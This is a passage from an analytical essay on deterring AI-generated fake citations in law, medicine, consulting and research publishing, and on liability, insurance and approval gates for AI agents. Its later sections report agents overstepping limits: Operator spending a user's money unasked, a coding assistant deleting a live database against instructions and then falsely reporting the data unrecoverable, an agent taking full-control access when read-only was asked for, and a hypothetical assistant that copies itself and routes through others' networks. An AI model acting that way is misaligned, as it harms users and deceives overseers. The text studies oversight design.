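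Even alerts that clinicians often override seem to help on average. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that tracked patients reported better outcomes. Hospitals may be less likely to publish their failures, however. An alert that changes only one order in seven still changes about 140 in every thousand. In one exception, infections at the site of surgery rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the courses of preventive antibiotics given to heart-surgery patients. This problem differs from alert fatigue because an alert that gives the wrong advice does more damage when clinicians follow it.

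After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals kept a system in which a pharmacist calls any clinician who orders both drugs, and the two decide whether to change the prescription. The nearest equivalent in a court is a clerk's review of flagged citations. A court can also make up for a delay by backdating a blocked brief, but a hospital can't undo a delay in giving antibiotics. These alerts all check an order that a clinician placed and can reconsider, which would not be true if an AI system prescribed on its own.

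### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney said he had alerted the media. Fortune also reported that Deloitte's report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

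The journalist's list appears in letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It had also cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design, but according to the journalist the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Both kinds of error also appear in legal briefs.

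Deloitte's staff apologised and told the department that the errors were limited to badly transcribed citations. On 2 September the firm told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. Her department had agreed to the use of AI tools for a different task, analysing computer code.

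Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte paid. The contract had made that instalment conditional on a report of professional quality, so she did not need to show bad faith, whereas a New York judge acting without a motion would. CFO Dive puts the original contract at about A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the fee. The payment schedule determined that share, regardless of the harm or the chance of detection.

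It was still large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the report had 100 references, and a junior consultant who costs A$200 an hour needed six minutes to look up each one. Checking them all would cost A$2,000. If an unchecked list had a 50% chance of containing a fake, the check would pay for itself as long as the chance of losing the instalment over that fake was above about 4%. The failure was more likely procedural. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm already had a review procedure, much as the law firms had AI policies that their lawyers ignored.

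Deloitte sent a corrected report twelve weeks after the original and maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Its list of corrections included a new note on the AI use the department had approved, but none on the use of AI for citations.

### What changed after the refund

*Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the Australian government was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. Losing that status would cost a firm that depends on public contracts far more than one instalment. The government also planned new contract clauses. According to the Oberon Review, one would keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, and another would require them to be open about using it.

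The government already had model clauses on AI, which it published in March 2025, according to AGS, its legal service. That was three months after it hired Deloitte. The law firm Mallesons explains that under these clauses a supplier needs the agency's written approval before it uses an AI system. This is a check beforehand, but it covers only the decision to use AI. The department might have learned in advance that software would be completing the citations, and might have asked for them to be checked, but the approval itself would not have exposed any fake books.

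A second Australian report suggests that disclosing the use of AI does little to make work accurate. The state of Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to study a merger of three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, the report still cited sources that do not exist, and critics began pointing them out after a Reddit post. Guardian Australia then found mistakes in the sums. The total of two costs was given as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, an error that a reference checker would have missed.

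The penalties grew as the errors did. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reported on 22 October that the state had ordered corrections. Within days the state asked for a quick refund. On 25 November Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reported that the state had suspended the firm from government work. The WA Government's *Debarment Regime* allows the head of the state's finance department to suspend or debar a supplier from work across government, the closest thing consulting has to suspending a lawyer's licence.

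Deloitte may have written the university study before it paid the first refund, because the state lists the study as a 2025 report. The study therefore doesn't show that the refund failed to deter Deloitte. Stanciuc adds that the rival firms KPMG and PwC had similar trouble with AI-written reports in 2026. That is some evidence that publicity was not enough, though nobody has counted the consulting reports that contain no fakes.

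Under a contract, only the client can demand a refund, and a client that has already relied on a report may prefer to defend it. A lawyer's opponent, by contrast, has an interest in exposing errors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a provincial government in Canada that attributed several nonexistent studies to real researchers. In August 2026 a watchdog said it could not investigate, according to *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026). Brake also found emails showing that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to press questions.

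In all three cases, outsiders exposed the errors because they could read the report. Much consulting work is confidential. If the only reader is a client who trusts the firm, the chance of detection could be close to zero, and a 22% refund would deter hardly anyone.

### Invented references in research papers

Other scientists review conference papers before publication, but invented references still get through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review (2026)* reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited sources that do not exist (about 1%). At ICLR, another AI conference, reviewers gave some submissions with hallucinations a score of 8 out of 10. Reviewers who are judging whether a method works have little reason to look up every reference.

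Publishing has better evidence on trends than law does, because researchers can search every paper instead of waiting for a complaint. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers with invented references, most of them from 2025 and half from a single conference, EMNLP 2025. Unlike the rise in Charlotin's count, this increase can't come from better detection, because they searched both years. Some of it may come from growth in the number of papers.

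*Testing Our Foundations (2026)* found the same pattern in research on computing education, with 30 verified hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of its data. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The absence of verified cases in older papers suggests that ordinary human carelessness rarely produces errors of this kind.

The same study suggests how an automatic check at submission would perform. It started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed about one in fifteen as hallucinated. Its standard was deliberately conservative, so some of the others may also be fake, but a system that rejected every suspicious reference would have blocked many honest authors. One of the confirmed fakes had the title and venue of a real paper but listed prominent authors who had not written it. A check that only searched for titles would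 have accepted it, just as a check for existing citation numbers would have accepted *Petersen* in *Mata*.

Publishers have also begun to use sanctions. In May 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI model's output. Examples of such evidence include citations to nonexistent papers and a leftover comment from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). The Next Web calls the ban the first formal penalty of this kind by a major preprint platform.

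A year's ban is severe in fields where most people read new work on arXiv first, but it may rarely be imposed. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Suppose a site receives 20,000 papers a month and 1% contain an invented reference, as at NeurIPS. Moderators would then have to prove 200 cases a month beyond dispute. The high standard of proof protects authors who merely mistype a reference, but it slows each case. A milder penalty applied to almost every invented reference might deter more authors.

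When banned authors return, arXiv will accept their papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This resembles the conditions that New York judges place on litigants who have cited fake cases, and it has a similar flaw, since peer review failed to catch the fakes at NeurIPS.

### Four professions compared

| | Law | Medicine (prescribing) | Consulting | Research publishing |
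|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the error | The opponent or the judge | Software or a pharmacist; otherwise whoever treats the patient | Academics, journalists, members of the public | Readers and researchers who search for fakes |
| How soon | Two weeks in *Mata*; sometimes never | At the time of the order, or after the patient bleeds | Seven weeks in the federal Deloitte case; perhaps never if the report is confidential | Often only after acceptance |
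| Can it be undone? | Usually, at other people's expense | Before the dose, yes; a serious bleed, often not | The text can, but not always decisions based on it | Yes, though uncorrected copies remain |
| Main instrument | Sanctions | Soft gates, backed by pharmacists | Refunds and loss of contracts | Peer review, and now bans |
| Best evidence | Counts of court decisions | A randomised trial and a review of 69 studies | A handful of cases | Searches of all papers at a conference |

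Sanctions should work best where somebody has a reason to look for errors, as a lawyer's opponent does. Nobody hired Rudge to check Deloitte's footnotes, and the people who search conference papers for errors do so out of interest or for publicity. If the effect of sanctions is hard to detect even in law, there is less reason to rely on them in consulting and publishing.

Medicine uses checks that can block an action because an error can cause permanent harm. But a mistaken block can also cause permanent harm, which is why the ethics board stopped the Pennsylvania trial. With invented references, the harm from an error is usually reversible, and so is the harm from a mistaken block. A scientist whose genuine reference fails a check can send in a copy of the paper the next day, and a consulting client can usually wait a few days. Conferences could therefore use stricter checks than hospitals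 can, although stopping each error would bring a smaller benefit.

Consulting has no single system through which all work must pass, like a hospital's ordering system or a court's filing system, but a government could check a firm's sources before paying its final invoice. It could withhold the last instalment until the firm supplied a working link or a copy for every source, and have its own staff open a random sample of twenty. If 5% of the sources were fake, the sample would include at least one fake about 64% of the time. That is far above the 4% chance of losing the instalment at which Deloitte's check would have paid for itself, and detection would not depend on an academic reading the footnotes.

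Conferences are also well placed to run an equivalent of the Pennsylvania trial. The organisers could send an automatic reference report to a randomly chosen half of the authors when they submit, and check the final versions of all accepted papers by hand. Nobody's medical treatment would be at risk, and with several thousand papers the organisers would know within one review cycle whether a soft gate reduces invented references and how many genuine ones it flags.

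## Sanctions when an AI agent acts without review

Professional sanctions rest on the assumption that somebody signed the work, could have checked it, and will check more carefully next time to avoid another penalty. All of this was true of LoDuca in *Mata*. If an AI agent files the brief itself, nobody reads it before it is filed, which is when LoDuca could have checked his.

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early consumer agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) says that Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and that the same failed safeguard might have allowed much larger purchases. Punishing the user would have achieved little, because the user's only mistake was to trust the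 agent, and fining the agent would have achieved nothing, because it had no money of its own.

Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that penalties are a poor fit for AI agents in general, because penalties work by changing motives, while an agent's errors often come from a lack of competence. Schwartz didn't want to cite fake cases, but a penalty could at least make him check. When an agent makes the error, the penalty has to fall on a person who can change how the agent works.

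### Tracing an act to a responsible person

A court filing is easy to trace to a lawyer. The federal civil rules treat a document as signed if a lawyer authorised it, it came through the lawyer's account, and the lawyer's name is in the signature block. A lawyer who gives an agent the account password has probably authorised whatever it files, though the lawyer might dispute this if the agent ignored an instruction not to file.

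Most agents will act in places without such a system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

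People who run agents also have a reason to keep them hard to trace, in case something goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues compare this to hiding behind layers of subsidiaries, except that copying an agent is far easier than setting up a company.

Even when everyone involved is easy to identify, they can blame each other. Kolt calls this the problem of "many hands". One company may have trained the model, another may have built it into a legal product, and a law firm may have used it. Each could also blame the agent's independence. The ordinary law on employers and other principals could make this worse, because it often holds them liable only for agents they control. A firm could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less.

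Agents have one advantage over people here because they can automatically record everything they do. Castel could not establish whether Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* before the first filing, but an agent's log would have shown whether it had run such a search. Kolt describes proposals for such logs and for identifiers that show when an agent is involved. The logs would help only if the operator had to keep them and hand them over.

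### Deployers who cannot pay

Shavell showed that liability is a weak incentive for people who cannot pay for the harm they cause, and AI agents let a small business cause harm on a scale that once required a large one. Suppose a start-up with $100,000 runs an agent that writes and files briefs, and each faulty brief costs other people $5,000. The start-up can pay for 20 faulty briefs. Once it expects more than that, it has no financial reason to prevent the next one.

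Litigants who represent themselves could cause similar trouble. Someone with no assets could have an agent file a new motion every day, and the opponent would have to pay to answer each one.

### Errors that accumulate before the first penalty

In *Mata*, 113 days passed between the filing and the sanction. Suppose an agent files 50 briefs a week, each with 20 citations, and nobody reviews them. The lowest rate of fake citations that Liu and colleagues found was 1.23%. At that rate, about 22% of the agent's briefs, or 11 a week, would contain at least one fake. After 113 days, it would have filed 177 faulty briefs. A lawyer who filed one unchecked brief a week with the same model would have filed three or four faulty ones.

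| Share of citations that are fake | Faulty briefs per week | After 14 days | After 113 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1.23% | 11 | 22 | 177 |
| 6.57% | 37 | 74 | 600 |

The figures again assume that errors are independent. An agent that searches a case database should produce fewer fake citations than the chatbots Liu and colleagues tested, but even if only one citation in a thousand were fake, it would file 16 faulty briefs before the first penalty.

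The table includes 14 days because that is how long Avianca's lawyers took to report that they could not find the cases. An operator who stopped the agent after 14 days would have filed 22 faulty briefs instead of 177. High volume also makes an early complaint more likely. If each faulty brief has an even chance of drawing an objection within two weeks, the chance that none of the 11 filed in the first week draws one is about one in 2,000.

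But someone has to read the complaint and act on it. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's reply without reading it, and a firm that leaves filing to an agent may leave the incoming mail to it as well. Each opponent and judge sees only one brief, so only the operator can easily see that the errors form a pattern. Courts could give operators a reason to read complaints by making the penalty much heavier for any fake citation that an agent files after the first complaint.

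A quick complaint doesn't help if the first error does irreversible damage. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction not to change the code. The assistant then falsely reported that the data could not be recovered.

### A duty to choose, configure and supervise

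A lawyer who reviewed everything an agent wrote would lose much of the benefit of having one. At the $900 per brief assumed earlier, checking 50 briefs a week would cost $45,000. The law could instead require the lawyer to choose a suitable agent, set it up properly and track how well it performs.

Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. Under the *Restatement*, principals are liable for harm that results from their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Firms could not then escape liability by leaving an agent unsupervised, because the lack of supervision could itself be negligent.

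Sanctions may work better on this duty than on the duty to check each brief. Suppose courts penalise 27% of faulty briefs at $3,000 each, in line with Vaquill's figures for lawyers. An agent that files 11 faulty briefs a week then costs its operator about $8,900 a week in expected penalties. That is far too little to justify $45,000 of checking, but it would easily justify spending $20,000 once to connect the agent to a case database and test it. If this removed nearly all the fakes, it would pay for itself in under three weeks, or in about five if courts penalised only half as many briefs.

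Supervision could also help someone notice a problem sooner. If a lawyer checked five random briefs a week, at a cost of $4,500, the sample would include a faulty one 71% of the time at the 1.23% rate, so the lawyer would usually discover the problem within two weeks. Sampling is much less useful when errors are rare. At one fake per thousand citations, the lawyer would need about ten weeks on average, and the agent would have filed about ten faulty briefs by then.

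Sanctions are harder to assign when an agent makes an error despite good supervision. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco released the law firm because it had a sensible AI policy, and punished the lawyers who had ignored that policy. If an agent had added the fake citations, there might have been no such lawyers to punish, and then the prisoner's side would have had nobody to recover its costs from. A court could avoid this by making even a careful deployer pay the opponent's costs, and reserving suspensions and fines for negligent supervision.

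The *Restatement* also limits negligence to foreseeable harm. This limit should not protect lawyers who cite fake cases, since the profession has had years of warning. Kolt doubts that it suits AI agents in general, because their behaviour is hard to predict. A deployer might plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular purchase or deletion by its agent.

Kolt would divide liability among the companies involved by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The answer to both is often the developer. If 200 law firms each spent $20,000 connecting the same agent to a database, they would spend $4 million in total on work the developer could do once. A large developer can also pay when a small deployer cannot. But the developer does not know what instructions a firm gave the agent, or whether anybody at the firm read the complaints, so the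 firm needs an incentive too.

Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills. Kolt warns that if courts applied this rule to AI and held specialised legal agents to a higher standard than general ones, wealthy developers might stop making the specialised agents. That would leave the market to smaller companies with fewer resources, which would be less able to pay for the agents' errors.

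### Making the agent itself liable

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification for AI agents. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agent itself.

They think thin identification is not enough. If a Walmart employee committed murder, it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart. The company might have had no way of knowing, while the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Similarly, even people who train and instruct an AI agent carefully can't predict every decision it makes.

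But punishing an agent requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's actions will not deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them is punished, one can take the blame while the other carries on. Similarly, shutting down one copy of an agent may deter nothing if thousands of other copies pursue the same goal.

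One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI would need a digital certificate to act for the company, so every recognised action could be traced to a human owner. Damages would take away money and computing power that the AI managers need to pursue their goals. This would give them a reason to avoid breaking the law and to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals.

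Kolt is sceptical of this kind of incentive because AI agents do not value money by default, and designing them to protect their own funds would give them a conflict of interest with the people they work for. Arbel and colleagues reply to the first point that an agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake, because almost any goal takes resources. They have also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties.

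The simulation is weak evidence about fake citations, because an agent that believes a case is real will not expect a penalty for citing it. An A-corp could respond to earlier fines by buying a better citation checker, as a law firm could. But fines would also give it a reason to hide its errors, as some lawyers did after opponents caught them. Its client would then rely on an agent that could lose money by being honest, which is the conflict Kolt warns about.

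The certificate would make tracing much easier, but it would not ensure that the A-corp could pay. An A-corp with $1,000 in the bank would be judgment-proof, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. For lawyers, a licence and a filing account already provide most of the benefit of thin identification, and thick identification would probably add little.

If the law gave agents their own duties, it would have to define what to expect of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers an alternative: asking whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The essay favours actual duties, mainly because AI agents may think and act so differently from people. Rule 11's requirement of a "reasonable inquiry" shows the difficulty of applying a human standard to an agent. For a lawyer with a deadline tomorrow,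 that inquiry might not include rereading every familiar case, but an agent that could open all 20 cases in a minute could not give lack of time as an excuse.

### Insurance

An insurer could compensate victims when the deployer can't, and require precautions before the agent files anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the main tools. Insurers can set premiums according to each client's risk, make clients pay part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to cover those who don't follow safety standards. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

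In the earlier example, the agent's expected penalties come to about $460,000 a year. A database check that removed 90% of the faulty briefs would reduce this to $46,000. An insurer that knew these figures could charge a firm without the check ten times as much as a firm with it. The firm would then pay for its poor setup when it bought the policy, before the agent had made any errors. If the policy excluded fines, the insurer would pay only claims from clients and others who lost money, and the difference in premiums would probably be smaller.

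Insurance can also make firms less careful, so Trout judges it by whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. Sometimes they don't, and critics he cites have found insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents and much less with small risks, where market pressure already adds to the effect of liability. He would therefore require insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few major AI developers. They would preferably buy it from a specialised insurer they own jointly, and could not use one owned by a single developer. By this reasoning, compulsory insurance for legal agents might not achieve much.

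Insurers can price frequent small errors more easily than catastrophes because they have more cases to learn from. An insurer with 200 law firms as clients might notice a faulty update to a popular agent before any single firm did. But it would also face claims from all 200 at once, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to spread.

### Proposed liability laws

Several proposals in the US Congress would hold developers more responsible for what their systems do. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would require leading AI companies to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations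 of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). In early December the bill was still a discussion draft.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. If such a law applied to modest financial losses, it could cover a brief that an agent filed on its own, because an opponent who spends money looking for the brief's fake cases is a third party. It would probably not have helped the person whose money Operator spent, because that person was the user. A user would need a different claim, perhaps under the contract with the developer.

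Senators from both parties want to impose criminal and civil liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models for misuse of those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

A Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act deals more directly with developers and deployers who can't pay. Developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn, and deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss it if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a deployer could also be liable in the developer's place, and developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. A law firm would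 then have a reason to buy its agent from a company that is likely to survive. The victim would still get nothing if neither the developer nor the deployer could pay.

Other proposals put nearly all of the liability on one side. *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, describes a bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they were careful, and would exempt deployers and users. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models. A lawyer who filed an AI-written brief without vetting it would remain liable to clients, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. That makes sense when the lawyer could have read the brief first, but less sense if the developer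 sold the agent as one that could file without review, because the lawyer would then be liable for a design that only the developer could change.

Making developers liable would do little to shorten the time before the first penalty. A lawsuit against a developer would probably take much longer than the 113 days in *Mata*, and the agent could keep filing in the meantime.

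## Gates on what AI agents may do

A gate can stop an agent's next filing immediately, while a lawsuit would come too late. The difficulty is knowing which actions to stop. Software can check a brief's citations against a database of real cases. Before an agent pays a supplier's invoice, software can also confirm that the supplier is on an approved list and that nobody has already paid the invoice. But it probably can't check whether the goods arrived in working order, because no database records that.

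A gate on actions therefore has to compare each action with something other than the right answer, such as the user's instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews the coding agent's actions before it takes them. In one case, someone at Anthropic asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account. The check stopped it because the role allowed far more than the person had asked for. The destination of an action can matter too, since code that is routinely sent to a company's private repository could leak secrets if it were sent to a public one.

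The gate also has to cover every other way of getting the same result. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A lawyer who gets a rejection notice will usually correct the brief or phone the clerk, but an agent may try a workaround, which can be worse than its first attempt.

### When a person has to approve

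Gates on agents differ mainly in how often a person makes the decision.

| Design | What the gate judges | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rules | Facts that software can look up | A limit on payments | Misses whatever the rules leave out |
| Approval of every action | Each action separately | A coding agent that asks before each command | People stop reading the requests |
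| Approval of irreversible actions | Only actions that nobody can undo | An agent that asks before deleting data | Someone must decide what counts as irreversible |
| Licensing | The system as a whole | Utah's prescription pilot | A good record does not guarantee the next action |

Automatic rules require almost no effort per action, but they help only if they are narrow. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for system commands. According to Anthropic, many of these permissions let the agent run practically anything.

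Approving every action uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each approval takes 15 seconds, the user spends 50 minutes of that hour approving actions.

Asking only about irreversible actions avoids most of this work, but it can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. A command that discards recent changes to a program is harmless if a copy exists and destructive if it doesn't, so Anthropic's check first looks at what the user has saved. Small actions can also add up. Few people would want to approve a $20 payment, but an agent could make 1,000 of them in a morning, so a limit on each payment needs a daily limit as well. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible. If a bank held an agent's payments for a day, the owner would have time to cancel a wrong one.

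### How much checking firms will pay for

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of verifying a task as

$$c_H = w\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the reviewer's wage, $t$ is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and $S$ is the reviewer's experience. A firm verifies the work only if this cost is below the amount it is willing to spend. A citation lookup takes seconds, but the effects of a badly chosen drug may not appear for months. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of agents' work, while human review remains slow. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing number of tasks that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. They add that automation removes the junior jobs in which future reviewers would have learned.

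They measure the resulting harm as

$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)L$$

where $L$ is the amount of work agents do, $s$ is the share that people verify, and $\tau$ measures how closely the agents do what people want, from 0 to 1. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, has enough reviewers for 800 of them, and $\tau$ is 0.95. Then $X$ is 10, the equivalent of ten agents doing nothing but unwanted work that nobody notices. If the firm doubles the number of agents without hiring more reviewers, $s$ falls from 80% to 40% and $X$ rises to 60.

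Each firm chooses how many agents to run and how much to verify, weighing the cost of verification against the liability it expects. Catalini and colleagues argue that spending on verification falls to the minimum as that liability approaches zero. They only sketch this result, but a simple example in the style of Shavell's model gives the same result. Suppose an agent's errors would cause $10,000 of harm a week, an hour of checking costs $100, and $x$ hours of checking reduce the harm to $10,000/(1+x)$ dollars. A firm that pays for all the harm will check for 9 hours a week. A firm that pays for a quarter of it will check for 4 hours, and one that pays for 1% will not check at all.

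A firm that adopts a gate voluntarily also decides how strict to make it. Suppose blocking an action costs $10 in delay and a wrong action does $1,000 of harm. It is then worth blocking any action with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. A firm that pays for only 5% of the harm loses $50 from a wrong action, so it will block only actions with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The firm could truthfully advertise that it checks everything its agent does, even though its gate lets through many actions worth blocking.

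Firms are probably most willing to adopt gates where they would bear the loss themselves. A coding agent that deletes data usually harms the company using it, so a gate protects that company, and automating the check also spares its staff constant requests for approval. A debt collector gets neither benefit from a gate that slows its agent to protect debtors.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms pay for the risks they create, instead of prescribing how firms build or use agents. Their suggestions include compulsory insurance, with standard incident reports and logs so that insurers can estimate the risk. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widespread harm that the most advanced systems could cause. They also want public funding for test data and tools, because one firm's work on verification also benefits its competitors, so each firm does too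 little of it.

It is cheaper for firms to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the agent and the checker have the same blind spots, more of the work will appear verified while its quality falls. Their model assumes this effect is large, but they do not measure it. Human approval also has serious problems.

### People who approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although some rejections may be a matter of taste.

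Anthropic also ran a controlled study, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which is itself an AI system, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

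Adding a person to the automated check would have increased the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers refused just six commands that the check allowed.

Asking for approval less often would help, but probably not enough, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Clinicians did better with the nearly hard stop in Pennsylvania, which appeared rarely and made them certify that the patient needed both drugs. People probably pay more attention to a request when they must give a reason than when they see a line of code beside an approve button.

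Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published when it announced that the automated check would become the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to read each request than a developer whose own project was at risk. The dangerous commands were planted, so the study cannot show whether the checker would miss the agent's own mistakes.

Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users could choose between the two modes, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

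### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a licence that gives an AI system more freedom in stages. The system, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

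Automatic rules allow the system to extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The system must pass complex cases to a physician.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases for a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. In phase one, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. The state requires evidence of safety before the pilot moves to the next phase, and it can change or cancel the pilot.

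Accounts differ on how many cases physicians must review. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that they must review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that they must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of later ones. Serious errors may be rare enough for a small review to miss. If physicians found none in 250 renewals, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. One of Doctronic's founders expected that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Across 20,000 renewals, a 1.2% rate would mean 240 serious errors. If physicians found none in 1,250 renewals, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or 48 serious errors in 20,000 renewals.

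In the first five months covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician accepted 97% of the renewal recommendations. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. So about 2% of all requests received a renewal recommendation that no reviewing physician accepted, and about 9% went to a physician unnecessarily.

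These figures are less reassuring than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so this process could not catch a mistake the system and the first physician both made. The physicians also relied on information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. That record would give reviewers an independent source to check against, as a case database does for citations.

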